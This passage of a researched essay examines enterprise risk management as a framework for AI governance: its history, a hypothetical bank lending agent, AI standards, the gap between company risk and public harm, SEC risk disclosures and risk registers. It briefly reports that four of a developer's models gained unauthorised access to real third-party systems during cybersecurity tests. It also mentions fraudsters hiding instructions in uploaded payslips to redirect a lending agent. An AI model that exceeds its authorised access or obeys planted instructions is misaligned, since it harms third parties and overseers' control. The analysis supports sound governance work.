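# Enterprise risk management as a basis for AI governance: what it borrows from corporate practice and what it leaves out

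## What enterprise risk management is and how it came to be applied to AI

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the coordinated process by which an organisation identifies, assesses, responds to and reports all the risks to its objectives. A company using ERM keeps a single overview of everything that could seriously upset its plans, from a jump in interest rates to a warehouse fire, and its board of directors uses it to decide where money and attention should go. The proposal to apply ERM to artificial intelligence is that a company should manage AI as it manages its other large risks. Someone takes charge of the risk, works out how bad it could be and tells the board, which decides how much of it the company will accept.

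Researchers, standards bodies and governments have made versions of this proposal, and in September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord that borrows parts of ERM. The approach is attractive partly because large companies already have the committees, staff and habits that ERM requires. But companies developed those habits to protect themselves, and many of the harms people fear most from AI would fall on people outside the company.

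### From accounting scandals to risk committees

ERM grew out of accounting. In 1985, after a series of scandals over false company accounts in the 1970s and early 1980s, five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsored a National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting. It soon became known as the Treadway Commission, after its first president, James C. Treadway Jr., a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission spent two years studying why such fraud happened and how companies could prevent it. Its sponsors stayed together as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), and in 1992 they published a framework for internal control, meaning the approvals, reconciliations and separation of duties that a company uses to keep its accounts reliable, run its operations properly and comply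 with the law.

In 2001 COSO hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to write a broader framework that would cover risks of every kind. Enron and WorldCom collapsed while the work was under way, and Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the managers of public companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. COSO published its ERM framework in 2004. It describes ERM as a process that runs across the whole enterprise, from the board down, and keeps risk within the organisation's risk appetite, meaning the broad amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its objectives. COSO conceded that the process can fail because people misjudge risks, employees collude to get round controls, or senior managers override it. A revision in 2017 tied risk more closely to strategy, so that directors would consider risk while choosing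 a strategy as well as after choosing it.

The other widely used framework is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2009 and revised in 2018. ISO reviewed the 2018 version in 2023 and kept it as the current version. It is shorter and more general than COSO's framework and is intended for any organisation, public or private. It offers guidance and is not intended for certification. Both frameworks define risk in terms of its effect on the organisation's own objectives, which matters a great deal when they are applied to AI.

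Market institutions and lawmakers then turned the guidance into ordinary practice. The New York Stock Exchange required the audit committees of listed companies to discuss how management assesses and handles risk. In 2008 the rating agency Standard & Poor's announced that it would consider ERM when rating non-financial companies, so a weak programme could raise a company's borrowing costs. After that year's financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required large, publicly traded bank holding companies to set up a risk committee of the board.

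Banks have gone furthest with ERM. Pielichata (2026), in *How enterprise risk rose to the top of the bank*, reports that ERM there has grown from a support function into one that identifies strategic risks for the board. In a benchmarking exercise among banks, Santos (2026), in *ERM's influence is growing as its ranks are shrinking*, found that ERM teams were taking on new threats such as AI and geopolitical risk, but most reported flat or falling headcount. An existing risk department may therefore lack the staff to take on AI.

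### The cycle in a bank that lends with AI

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read loan applications and recommend which to approve. The agent runs on a language model that another company trained. That company is the model's developer, and the bank is a deployer, a company that uses a model in its own business.

American bank examiners have had guidance on this kind of use since 4 November 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a presidential order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* The OCC uses the new term for the technologies that US law already defines as AI.

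The bank begins with its **objectives**. It wants to answer applicants within a day instead of a week, without increasing loan losses or breaking lending law. Its board has already set a risk appetite, such as accepting moderate loan losses for the sake of growth but very little legal risk. The OCC does not require a separate appetite for AI, though a board may adopt one. The bank also writes down what the agent is for. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what such a document may contain, including what the agent is not designed to do, which data it may read, which actions it may take and when a person must review or suspend it.

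Next, staff from lending, technology and the legal department **identify** what could go wrong. The agent might refuse sound borrowers, approve bad ones, treat racial groups differently, leak applicants' data, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an uploaded payslip. Its behaviour might also change after the developer updates the model. The staff enter these risks in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, rating, treatment and status. The risk owner is the named person answerable for managing a risk. For unfair refusals, that would sensibly be the head of consumer lending, who can change how the bank lends, rather than the engineer who installed the software.

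The bank then **assesses** how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. Inherent risk is the level before any safeguards. It depends less on technical sophistication than on the consequences of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much authority the bank has given the system. In its framework, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A wrong refusal is hard to reverse, since the applicant may have lost the house by the time the bank corrects the mistake.

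To **treat** a risk, a company can avoid it by dropping the activity, reduce it with safeguards, share it through insurance or contracts, or accept it. The bank chooses to reduce its risk by requiring a loan officer to approve every refusal before it goes out, which examiners call "human-in-the-loop". In the weaker alternative, "human-on-the-loop", an officer watches the agent at work and can step in. The bank then compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, with its risk appetite. If the residual risk of discriminatory lending is still too high, the bank has to add safeguards or give up the project.

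Once the agent is in use, the bank **monitors** it against a risk tolerance, the maximum acceptable level of a specific risk. The tolerance might be that loan officers overturn no more than three in every hundred refusals. The overturn rate is a key risk indicator, a measurable signal of how large the risk is. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as the share of refusals that an officer studied for more than a minute. The bank needs both because a falling overturn rate could mean that the agent has improved, or that tired officers have begun to approve whatever it recommends. Averages can also mislead, so the OCC framework covers rare events that could do material harm as well as average performance.

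Finally, the risk owner **reports** through a central risk team to senior management and the board's risk committee. These reports may cover important uses of AI, changes to them, incidents, breaches of controls and compensation to customers. Internal audit, a unit of the company that is independent of management, tests the risk management and gives the board assurance, which is an independent opinion on whether controls exist and work as described. The cycle repeats when the developer updates the model or the bank changes its plans.

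A competent lending department could have done most of the work described so far alone. It becomes enterprise risk management when the bank combines its departments' risk registers. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Witte (2026) recommends that technology risk registers feed an enterprise-wide risk profile. Suppose the bank's fraud team and its customer service desk have each bought agents that run on the same developer's model as the lending department's. Each department records a modest risk of an outage. Only someone who reads all three registers will notice that one outage would stop lending, fraud checks and customer service at the same time. The OCC does not require banks to combine their AI risks in this way, so each bank decides for itself whether to seek the most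 distinctive benefit of ERM.

### Safety engineering and legal compliance

ERM overlaps with safety engineering, and people who work on AI safety may mistake one for the other, but the two start from different questions. Safety engineers ask whether a system can hurt anyone, and they work outwards from the hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, includes two of their methods in its survey of AI risk management. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. The other is system safety analysis, which traces how failures of components, people and surroundings can combine into a hazard that no single part would have produced.

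Risk managers ask what could keep the organisation from meeting its objectives, and they need answers that a board can compare. NIST opened a draft for comment in October 2026, and its announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), advises organisations to express technology risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can weigh them against risks unrelated to technology. A safety engineer would trace the lending agent's error from a misread payslip to a family's lost house purchase and count that harm even if the family never complained, while a risk manager would more naturally count lost business, complaints, fines and bad press.

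A good ERM programme can fund safety engineering, and it needs the results, because nobody can fill in a risk register without knowing how the system fails. A well-organised programme shows at most that the company has a way to hear about the danger and act on it, which is not evidence that the system is safe.

Legal compliance is narrower than ERM. The bank cannot set a risk appetite for racial discrimination, however profitable, because the law forbids it. US law also requires the bank to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, even if its agent's decisions are hard to explain. Morrison Foerster notes that AI does not change these duties, although its opacity and speed can make it harder to work out how a rule applies or to detect a breach. ERM also covers the many decisions that the law leaves open. For example, a bank may lawfully run three departments on one developer's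 model, and it uses risk management to decide whether it should. The OCC framework itself guides examiners and creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

### How the practice reached AI

The main American standard is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce it as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework groups the work under four functions. Govern covers accountability, policies and culture. Under Map, an organisation establishes the context of an AI system and identifies its risks; under Measure, it analyses them; and under Manage, it sets priorities and responds. These functions clearly resemble the ERM cycle. The framework is not specific to any sector or use, so a hospital and a model developer can both adopt it, and each must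 decide for itself what results are acceptable.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Of these, misinformation matters most for ERM. False information that spreads through a society may do little harm to the company whose model produced it, so a company would be likely to leave it off its own list of risks.

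ISO, together with the International Electrotechnical Commission, drew more directly on corporate practice. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on applying the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. Unlike ISO 31000, it allows for certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a company meets the requirements. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company can still build a dangerous model.

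Meanwhile, researchers had begun to recommend corporate risk practices to the developers of the most advanced models. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied a division of work well established in banking to AI companies. It separates the people who run the business and own its risks, the people who advise and challenge them, and internal audit. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, academia and civil society, 51 responded, rating 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

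Support for ERM was lukewarm, with an average score of 1.0, compared with 1.39 across all the practices and 1.9 for testing models for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know", the highest share for any item. A board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team all scored higher than ERM, even though companies build ERM programmes from these parts. The most likely explanation is that many AI experts in 2023 did not know the term or could not tell what ERM would involve at an AI developer, but respondents were not asked for their reasons.

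By 2026, the vocabulary of risk management was established in AI governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance, and places governance at the centre because it supports the other three. The governance techniques it lists include risk registers and the allocation of responsibility for risks within an organisation. It also warns that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited, partly because too few incidents reach people who could study them. The case for applying ERM to AI therefore rests mostly on its record in other industries and on the reasoning behind its individual parts.

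### Two different proposals

People who recommend ERM for AI may want deployers to add AI to their existing risk management, or they may want the developers of the most capable models to build an ERM function directed at public safety. The two proposals are easy to confuse because they are described in the same words.

The proposal for deployers is modest. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it holds that AI can "introduce, amplify or modify" the operational, legal and credit risks that banks already manage. That seems right for the lending agent. Banks have long experience with bad loans and employ staff to prevent them, and examiners check their work. One bank's faulty agent can seriously harm applicants, but the harm is of a familiar kind.

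The task is much harder for developers. A developer may have to estimate the chance that its model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It has no loss records for such an event, and the victims would mostly be people outside the company. The developer proposal applies ERM's structures to the risks those people face. Some evaluators already grade companies on whether they have such structures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes criteria for a central risk function, a system for reporting risk to senior management and the board, people whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and internal audit. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, scored 0% on the first three and 10% on internal audit, where it received credit for promising to regularly review whether it follows its own framework. xAI's framework did not specify who, if anyone, was meant to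 tell the board about a dangerous model. The grades are based on published documents, however, and a company may have arrangements that it does not describe.

Success with one proposal is weak evidence for the other. ERM may help banks lend safely and still fail to stop a developer from releasing a model it should have held back. Doubts about whether it would stop the developer are no reason for a bank to leave its lending agent off its risk register. Confusing the two proposals does the most damage at AI developers, because they also face ordinary business risks such as lawsuits, outages and the loss of customers. A developer could run a complete ERM programme for those risks, describe it truthfully to investors and regulators, and still have nobody in it whose job is to prevent harm to the public.

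## Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

ERM can leave out harm to the public because its main frameworks define risk in terms of objectives. COSO's 2017 framework defines it as the chance that something will happen and "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives". ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". eCampusOntario's *COSO Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Framework*, a textbook chapter that compares the two, notes that both are concerned with objectives and that the effects can be good as well as bad.

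The ISO definition does not specify whose objectives it means, but the rest of the standard makes clear that they are the organization's. ISO (2018) describes its subject as "managing risk faced by organizations". The introduction to the 2009 edition refers more explicitly to "an organization's objectives".

Those objectives need not be about money. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, repeats ISO's note that objectives can have different aspects and apply at different levels. A developer could therefore adopt the objective that nobody should die because of its models. A terrorist attack planned with a model's help would then count as a risk even if the company lost no customers as a result. With such objectives, ERM can cover a good deal of harm to the public. But the company decides whether to adopt them, how much weight to give them against growth,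 and when to drop them. If it has none, harm that falls entirely on outsiders is not a risk at all under these definitions.

### Frameworks that count harm to other people

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes a broader view. It treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harms to people include physical danger, lost civil liberties, lost economic opportunity, discrimination against groups and damage to democratic participation. Ecosystems include the natural environment and interconnected systems such as global finance.

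On this view, a wrongly refused applicant's loss of a house is a harm in its own right. If a flaw in one developer's model led many banks to cut off credit in the same week, the harm would extend to the financial system. A bank that used only COSO's definition would record these harms only to the extent that it expected to suffer from them.

The EU has built a similar idea into company reporting. In ordinary financial reporting, accountants call information material if leaving it out could change the decisions of investors and lenders. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 introduced double materiality, which requires a company to report on a sustainability matter if the matter could affect its finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment.

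Suppose a developer's data centre draws water from a dry region. Even if water is a trivial part of its costs, a developer covered by the directive has to report the harm if nearby farmers lose their supply. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit this duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, but kept double materiality. The directive governs reporting, so a company that has reported the farmers' losses can keep drawing the water.

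Under Principle 17 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. They should find out how they harm or might harm people's rights, act on what they find, track the results and tell the public. The commentary on the principle allows companies to do this within their existing ERM, provided the work "goes beyond simply identifying and managing material risks to the company itself" and includes risks to the people whose rights are at stake.

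This condition can change which problem a company deals with first. A developer might learn that people are using its image model to make fake nude pictures of women in a country where it has no paying customers, while it faces a copyright suit at home. The suit would cost the company more, so an ordinary risk department would probably start with it. Under Principle 24, companies that cannot do everything at once should start with the most severe harms to people, which would put the women first. But the Guiding Principles do not bind companies, and a company can run its ERM programme without them.

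### Does the harm come back to the company?

A defender of ordinary ERM can reply that companies do not need a second definition of risk, because a company that harms the public will suffer for it. Victims sue, regulators impose fines, customers leave and good engineers find other jobs. A risk manager who looked far enough ahead would therefore count harm to the public among the risks to the company. If this argument is right, companies can protect the public with their existing programmes, without anyone having to rely on their goodwill.

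In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the party causing it does not pay. The defender claims that law and reputation turn AI's externalities back into ordinary business costs. That happens only if someone traces the harm to the company and the company pays in proportion to the harm. The payment must also come due within the company's planning horizon, and the company must be able to pay it.

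Some AI harms are easy to trace. A rejected applicant knows which bank refused the loan. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Philadelphia police identified a model from the developer Anthropic as the source of a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. But someone who falls for a phishing email may never learn whether a model wrote it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, mentions a Polish doctor whose skills eroded from relying too much on an algorithm. If a doctor in that position later misses a tumour, neither doctor nor patient is likely to think of the company that made the software.

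Developers can keep logs, governments can require them to, and lawyers paid a share of the damages have a strong motive to investigate. These replies are most convincing for a single dramatic event, which investigators would study for years. They are weaker for gradual harm, and weaker still for harm that many companies cause together.

A company may pay much less than the harm it caused, even when everyone agrees it is to blame. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but they are more reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and they have no ready measure for damage to public trust. Regulators often tie fines to the size of the company. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn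 of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, however much harm the breach caused.

Damage to a company's reputation is also a poor guide to the size of the harm it causes. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American companies caught misreporting their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

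This is probably because investors and customers punish a company that cheats them, but have less reason to leave one that harms strangers. AI users may be more public-spirited, but it would be unwise to count on that. A company's losses can also exceed the harm it does to others. Bad press over a chatbot's offensive joke may hurt the developer more than the joke hurts anyone else, and an ordinary ERM programme would rank the joke by the harm to the developer.

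Noam Kolt makes a related argument about AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He is concerned with catastrophes so rare that planners overlook them, and with broad, long-term harms such as automated systems that manipulate public information or destabilise political institutions. He argues that such diffuse harms do not fall on the organisations building AI, which therefore have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. In his view, lawmakers have not made up for this, because their proposals have mostly dealt with AI's immediate risks.

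A company may also not have to pay for the harm it causes until decades later. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the largest tobacco companies did not reach their main settlement with 46 states until 1998, when they agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. A manager making plans in 1964 would have had little financial reason to care, because at a discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in 34 years is worth about seven cents today. Rare disasters create a similar problem, since a chief executive who runs a 1% yearly risk of disaster for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before one happens.

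Investors and founders can both give a company reason to look further ahead. Share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, so a company's price may fall as soon as investors suspect a future liability. But investors can react only to dangers they know about, and the developer often knows its own models best. Founders who expect to stay in charge also have reason to think about the long run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects Anthropic's founders to largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares.

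### A harm larger than the company

Even if investigators trace the harm at once, courts award full damages, and the company's managers care about the distant future, the company may be too small to pay.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected social loss, the harm multiplied by its probability, is $20 billion a year. Limited liability protects the owners' other property, so they can lose no more than the value of the company. Their expected loss is therefore at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year.

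Engineers now propose a safeguard that costs $3 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster. It would save society an expected $10 billion a year, but only $0.5 billion of that would go to the company, so the company would lose $2.5 billion a year by buying it. A diligent risk manager with accurate numbers would recommend against the safeguard if they considered only the company's interests.

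The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court finds it owes. Shavell showed that such parties have too little incentive to reduce risk, engage too much in risky activities, and have less reason to buy liability insurance. The size of the problem depends partly on the legal rule. The figures above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company that bought the safeguard might then escape liability and save the whole $1 billion. That would double its incentive, but the incentive would still be well below $3 billion.

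A more valuable company has more to lose. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a company of that value faced the same hypothetical risk, the safeguard would more than pay for itself.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | Expected yearly loss with it | Yearly saving, before the $3 billion cost |
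|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Owners of a company worth $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Under strict liability, any company worth more than $600 billion would gain from buying the safeguard. Self-interest therefore gives the largest developers some reason to prevent a catastrophe, but less than society has. If the safeguard cost $8 billion, society would still gain from it and the owners of the larger company would not. If the possible harm were $20 trillion, halving the chance would be worth $100 billion a year to society and still only $7.5 billion to those owners. Human extinction has no sensible price, but the most the owners could lose as owners would still be the value of the company.

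Some of those owners do have more at stake. A pension fund with shares in a developer also has shares in hundreds of other companies, and a $2 trillion disaster would hurt many of them. The fund should want the safeguard even if the developer's managers do not. But it may have little power to insist on it, especially at a company whose founders keep control.

Insurance might help. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that it can correct incentives that were already too weak. In its example, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street benefits more from the work than the homeowner does. An insurer of AI developers would charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them.

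But judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy cover, so governments would probably have to require it. Insurers would also need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers could price risk but do little to reduce it. The largest harms may also be too big to insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

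### Evidence that ERM pays

In *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), a widely cited study in favour of ERM, Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg examined publicly traded American insurers. Companies do not have to announce that they have adopted ERM, so the researchers searched public records for signs of it, such as the appointment of a chief risk officer. They measured value by Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets. Because well-run insurers might be more likely to adopt ERM, Hoyt and Liebenberg modelled the decision to adopt it together with its effect on value. They found that insurers with ERM were worth roughly 20% more.

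That is a large difference, although a statistical model can only partly separate the effect of ERM from the effect of good management. Even if ERM caused all of it, the gain went to the insurers' owners. Owners gain when their company prevents a disaster, but also when it shifts the cost to someone else. For example, a developer could write contracts that make its customers bear the losses from a faulty model. Its risk register would look better and its shares might rise, but the model would be just as faulty. The result gives shareholders a good reason to want ERM, but it is little evidence that ERM makes the public safer.

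### What companies tell their investors

Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives outsiders a partial view of which AI risks companies take seriously. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%.

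The researchers then closely read the AI risk statements of 50 companies: the ten largest listed American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but did not describe it as part of their business. Legal risks took up the most space, averaging 11 sentences per report, followed by competition at eight. Harms of concern to society, such as fraud, discrimination and unreliable systems, averaged five.

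None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental harm from AI, the displacement of workers, dangerous capabilities, risks from interactions between AI systems, or the pollution of public information with AI-generated material. The ten technology companies included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. When the large technology companies discussed harm to society, they often attributed it to third parties who might misuse their models.

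Fifty companies is a small sample, and a keyword search can miss relevant passages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also acknowledge that the law requires companies to disclose only risks that are material to the business or its investors. Staff at these companies may well have considered dangerous capabilities and concluded that they posed no material risk to the business. That would be more worrying than an oversight for anyone who hopes ERM will protect the public, because the process would have worked as designed and still left the danger out.

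Anthropic took a very different approach when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, it filed a Form S-1 registration statement with the SEC, which includes a prospectus for investors (Anthropic, 2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in rival SpaceX's filing.

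In those pages, Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company concedes its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. The prospectus also covers dangerous capabilities and job displacement, both missing from the 50 annual reports.

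Two critics were still dissatisfied. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks the company is playing down the danger. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus presents each harm only as a risk to Anthropic. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, and he uses it to look for gaps in the prospectus, which mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering how its products could harm everyone else.

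Chakravorti's objection applies to any prospectus. Lawmakers require the document so that people buying shares know how they might lose money, so it has to describe even the end of humanity as a threat to the investment. Even if Anthropic had written the passage in the active voice, as Mowshowitz would prefer, it would still have been addressed to shareholders.

### What a warning obliges a company to do

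Securities law requires a company to describe its material risks accurately and keep the description up to date, but it does not require the company to reduce them. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 per share. If the filing is misleading, people who bought the shares can sue over the fall in their value. Securities law gives no claim to someone injured by one of the company's models.

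Investors can also sue a company for presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed such a suit against Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data but left its risk factors unchanged. The same rule may help to explain why Anthropic disclosed, as Mills reports, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests.

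Warnings mainly protect the company that gives them, because an investor who has read about a danger can hardly complain that the company hid it. But they can also help its opponents in court. People who sue for negligence generally have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company would struggle to deny this after describing the harm in a filing. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A warning may therefore add a little to a company's expected liability, and so to its reasons for taking care, but only up to the amount it can pay.

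Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so unlike most companies it must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the benefit of the wider public and report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public would have to rely on a shareholder to sue on their behalf. Directors' duties to oversee risk are likewise owed to the company and its shareholders.

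The more demanding obligations come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote and can revise. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to apply as its models become more capable. Rijo reports that in an amended filing of 2 November, the company told investors it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into effect.

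Investors and regulators could also hold a company to the steps of ERM. A company that warns investors about a catastrophe has identified the risk, and ERM then calls for the company to assign an owner, assess the risk, treat it and have someone senior decide to accept whatever risk remains. Anyone can ask a developer who owns the risk of catastrophe and who accepted the residual risk on the company's behalf, but securities law does not require the developer to answer.

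## The risk register and the scoring of risks

A developer's risk register should record who owns the risk of catastrophe and who accepted what remains of it. At its simplest, a register is a spreadsheet with one row for each risk. Staff add rows when they find new risks, owners keep them up to date, and directors usually see only the rows with the highest scores. A danger can therefore fail to reach the board because nobody could fit it into a row or because somebody gave it a low score.

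### One risk in two registers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes six fields for each risk in an AI developer's register. The entry first records the risk's owner and its inherent and residual levels, measured for the company's riskiest model. It then lists the key risk indicators, the safeguards and the key control indicators. Another field links the two kinds of indicator by stating how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches a given level of danger, and how much risk should then remain. The last field is an action plan with tasks, deadlines and resources. Without the linking field, a company might record a growing danger and an unchanged safeguard without noticing that the safeguard is no longer sufficient.

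The choice of owner matters because the owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains in a discussion of safety cases. The owner therefore needs the authority to delay a product or move money. Developers' published policies can be vague about who owns a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA 50% for risk ownership because it described clear roles but did not mention risk owners.

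Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include a short illustrative register for a developer. Its first risk, rated 15 with a rising trend, is that outsiders use a model's hacking abilities to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. They do not explain their scale, but 15 fits a common one on which staff rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The table below builds a full developer's entry around that rating, for a model that can find flaws in software, and places it beside the entry of a bank that uses the same model to check its own code. All the other details are hypothetical.

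| Field | Developer's entry | Bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the model to find unknown flaws in common software and attack hospitals, utilities and businesses | Criminals use AI to find flaws in the bank's systems, then steal data or stop payments |
| Owner | Head of product, who can delay or withdraw the model | Head of technology operations, who can take systems offline for repair |
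| Inherent level | Likelihood 4 × severity 5 = 20 | Likelihood 4 × severity 4 = 16 |
| Residual level | 3 × 5 = 15, rising | 3 × 4 = 12, steady |
| Key risk indicator | The model finds 55% of the flaws in a private test set | 12 critical flaws have gone unrepaired for over a week |
| Safeguards and key control indicator | Filters, identity checks and account monitoring; testers get past the filters in 4% of attempts | Code checks with the developer's model, rapid repairs and backups; staff repair 88% of critical flaws within two days |
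| Link between indicators | If the model finds over 50%, testers must succeed in under 2% of attempts; expected residual level 10 | If over 10 flaws are overdue, staff must repair 95% within two days; expected residual level 8 |
| Action plan | Offer the model only to approved security firms; improve the filters by 15 January; have outside testers check them by 31 January | Pause other software changes; hire four repair engineers by 1 March; test the backups every month |

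The developer's entry counts attacks on other people as harm, whether or not they also harm the developer. A developer that counted only harm to itself might well choose a severity below 5. The bank's entry covers only attacks on the bank. The bank would not remove this risk by cancelling its contract with the developer, because the criminals would still have the model. It would also lose a way of finding its own flaws.

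The developer's action plan also has a drawback that neither entry records. If the developer restricts the model, the bank loses one of its safeguards because it is not a security firm. Both companies could miss this even with complete and accurate registers.

### Why companies keep registers

The best argument for a register is that it gives each risk a named owner. The developer's security engineers, lawyers and product managers may all know that the model is good at finding flaws, but each group may assume that another is dealing with it. If the register lists the head of product as the risk's owner and 15 January as the deadline for improved filters, anyone can ask the head of product on 16 January whether the filters are ready.

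A register also gives a shared view of a problem to people who each know a different part of it. Campos and colleagues want the register to keep all employees informed about every risk. For example, a sales manager could see from it that the launch is late because testers still get past the filters in 4% of attempts.

Finally, a register gives other people a record they can check. Gomez and colleagues show how internal auditors could use one to plan their work. The auditors start from the cyberattack entry, trace how an attack might happen, and identify the points where the company could stop it, such as tests before release, filters, monitoring and incident response. Each of these becomes something to audit. In one illustrative finding, the company had deleted the data about an incident before anyone could investigate it, which the auditors could not have learned from a policy document promising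 "robust monitoring".

### How a score can mislead

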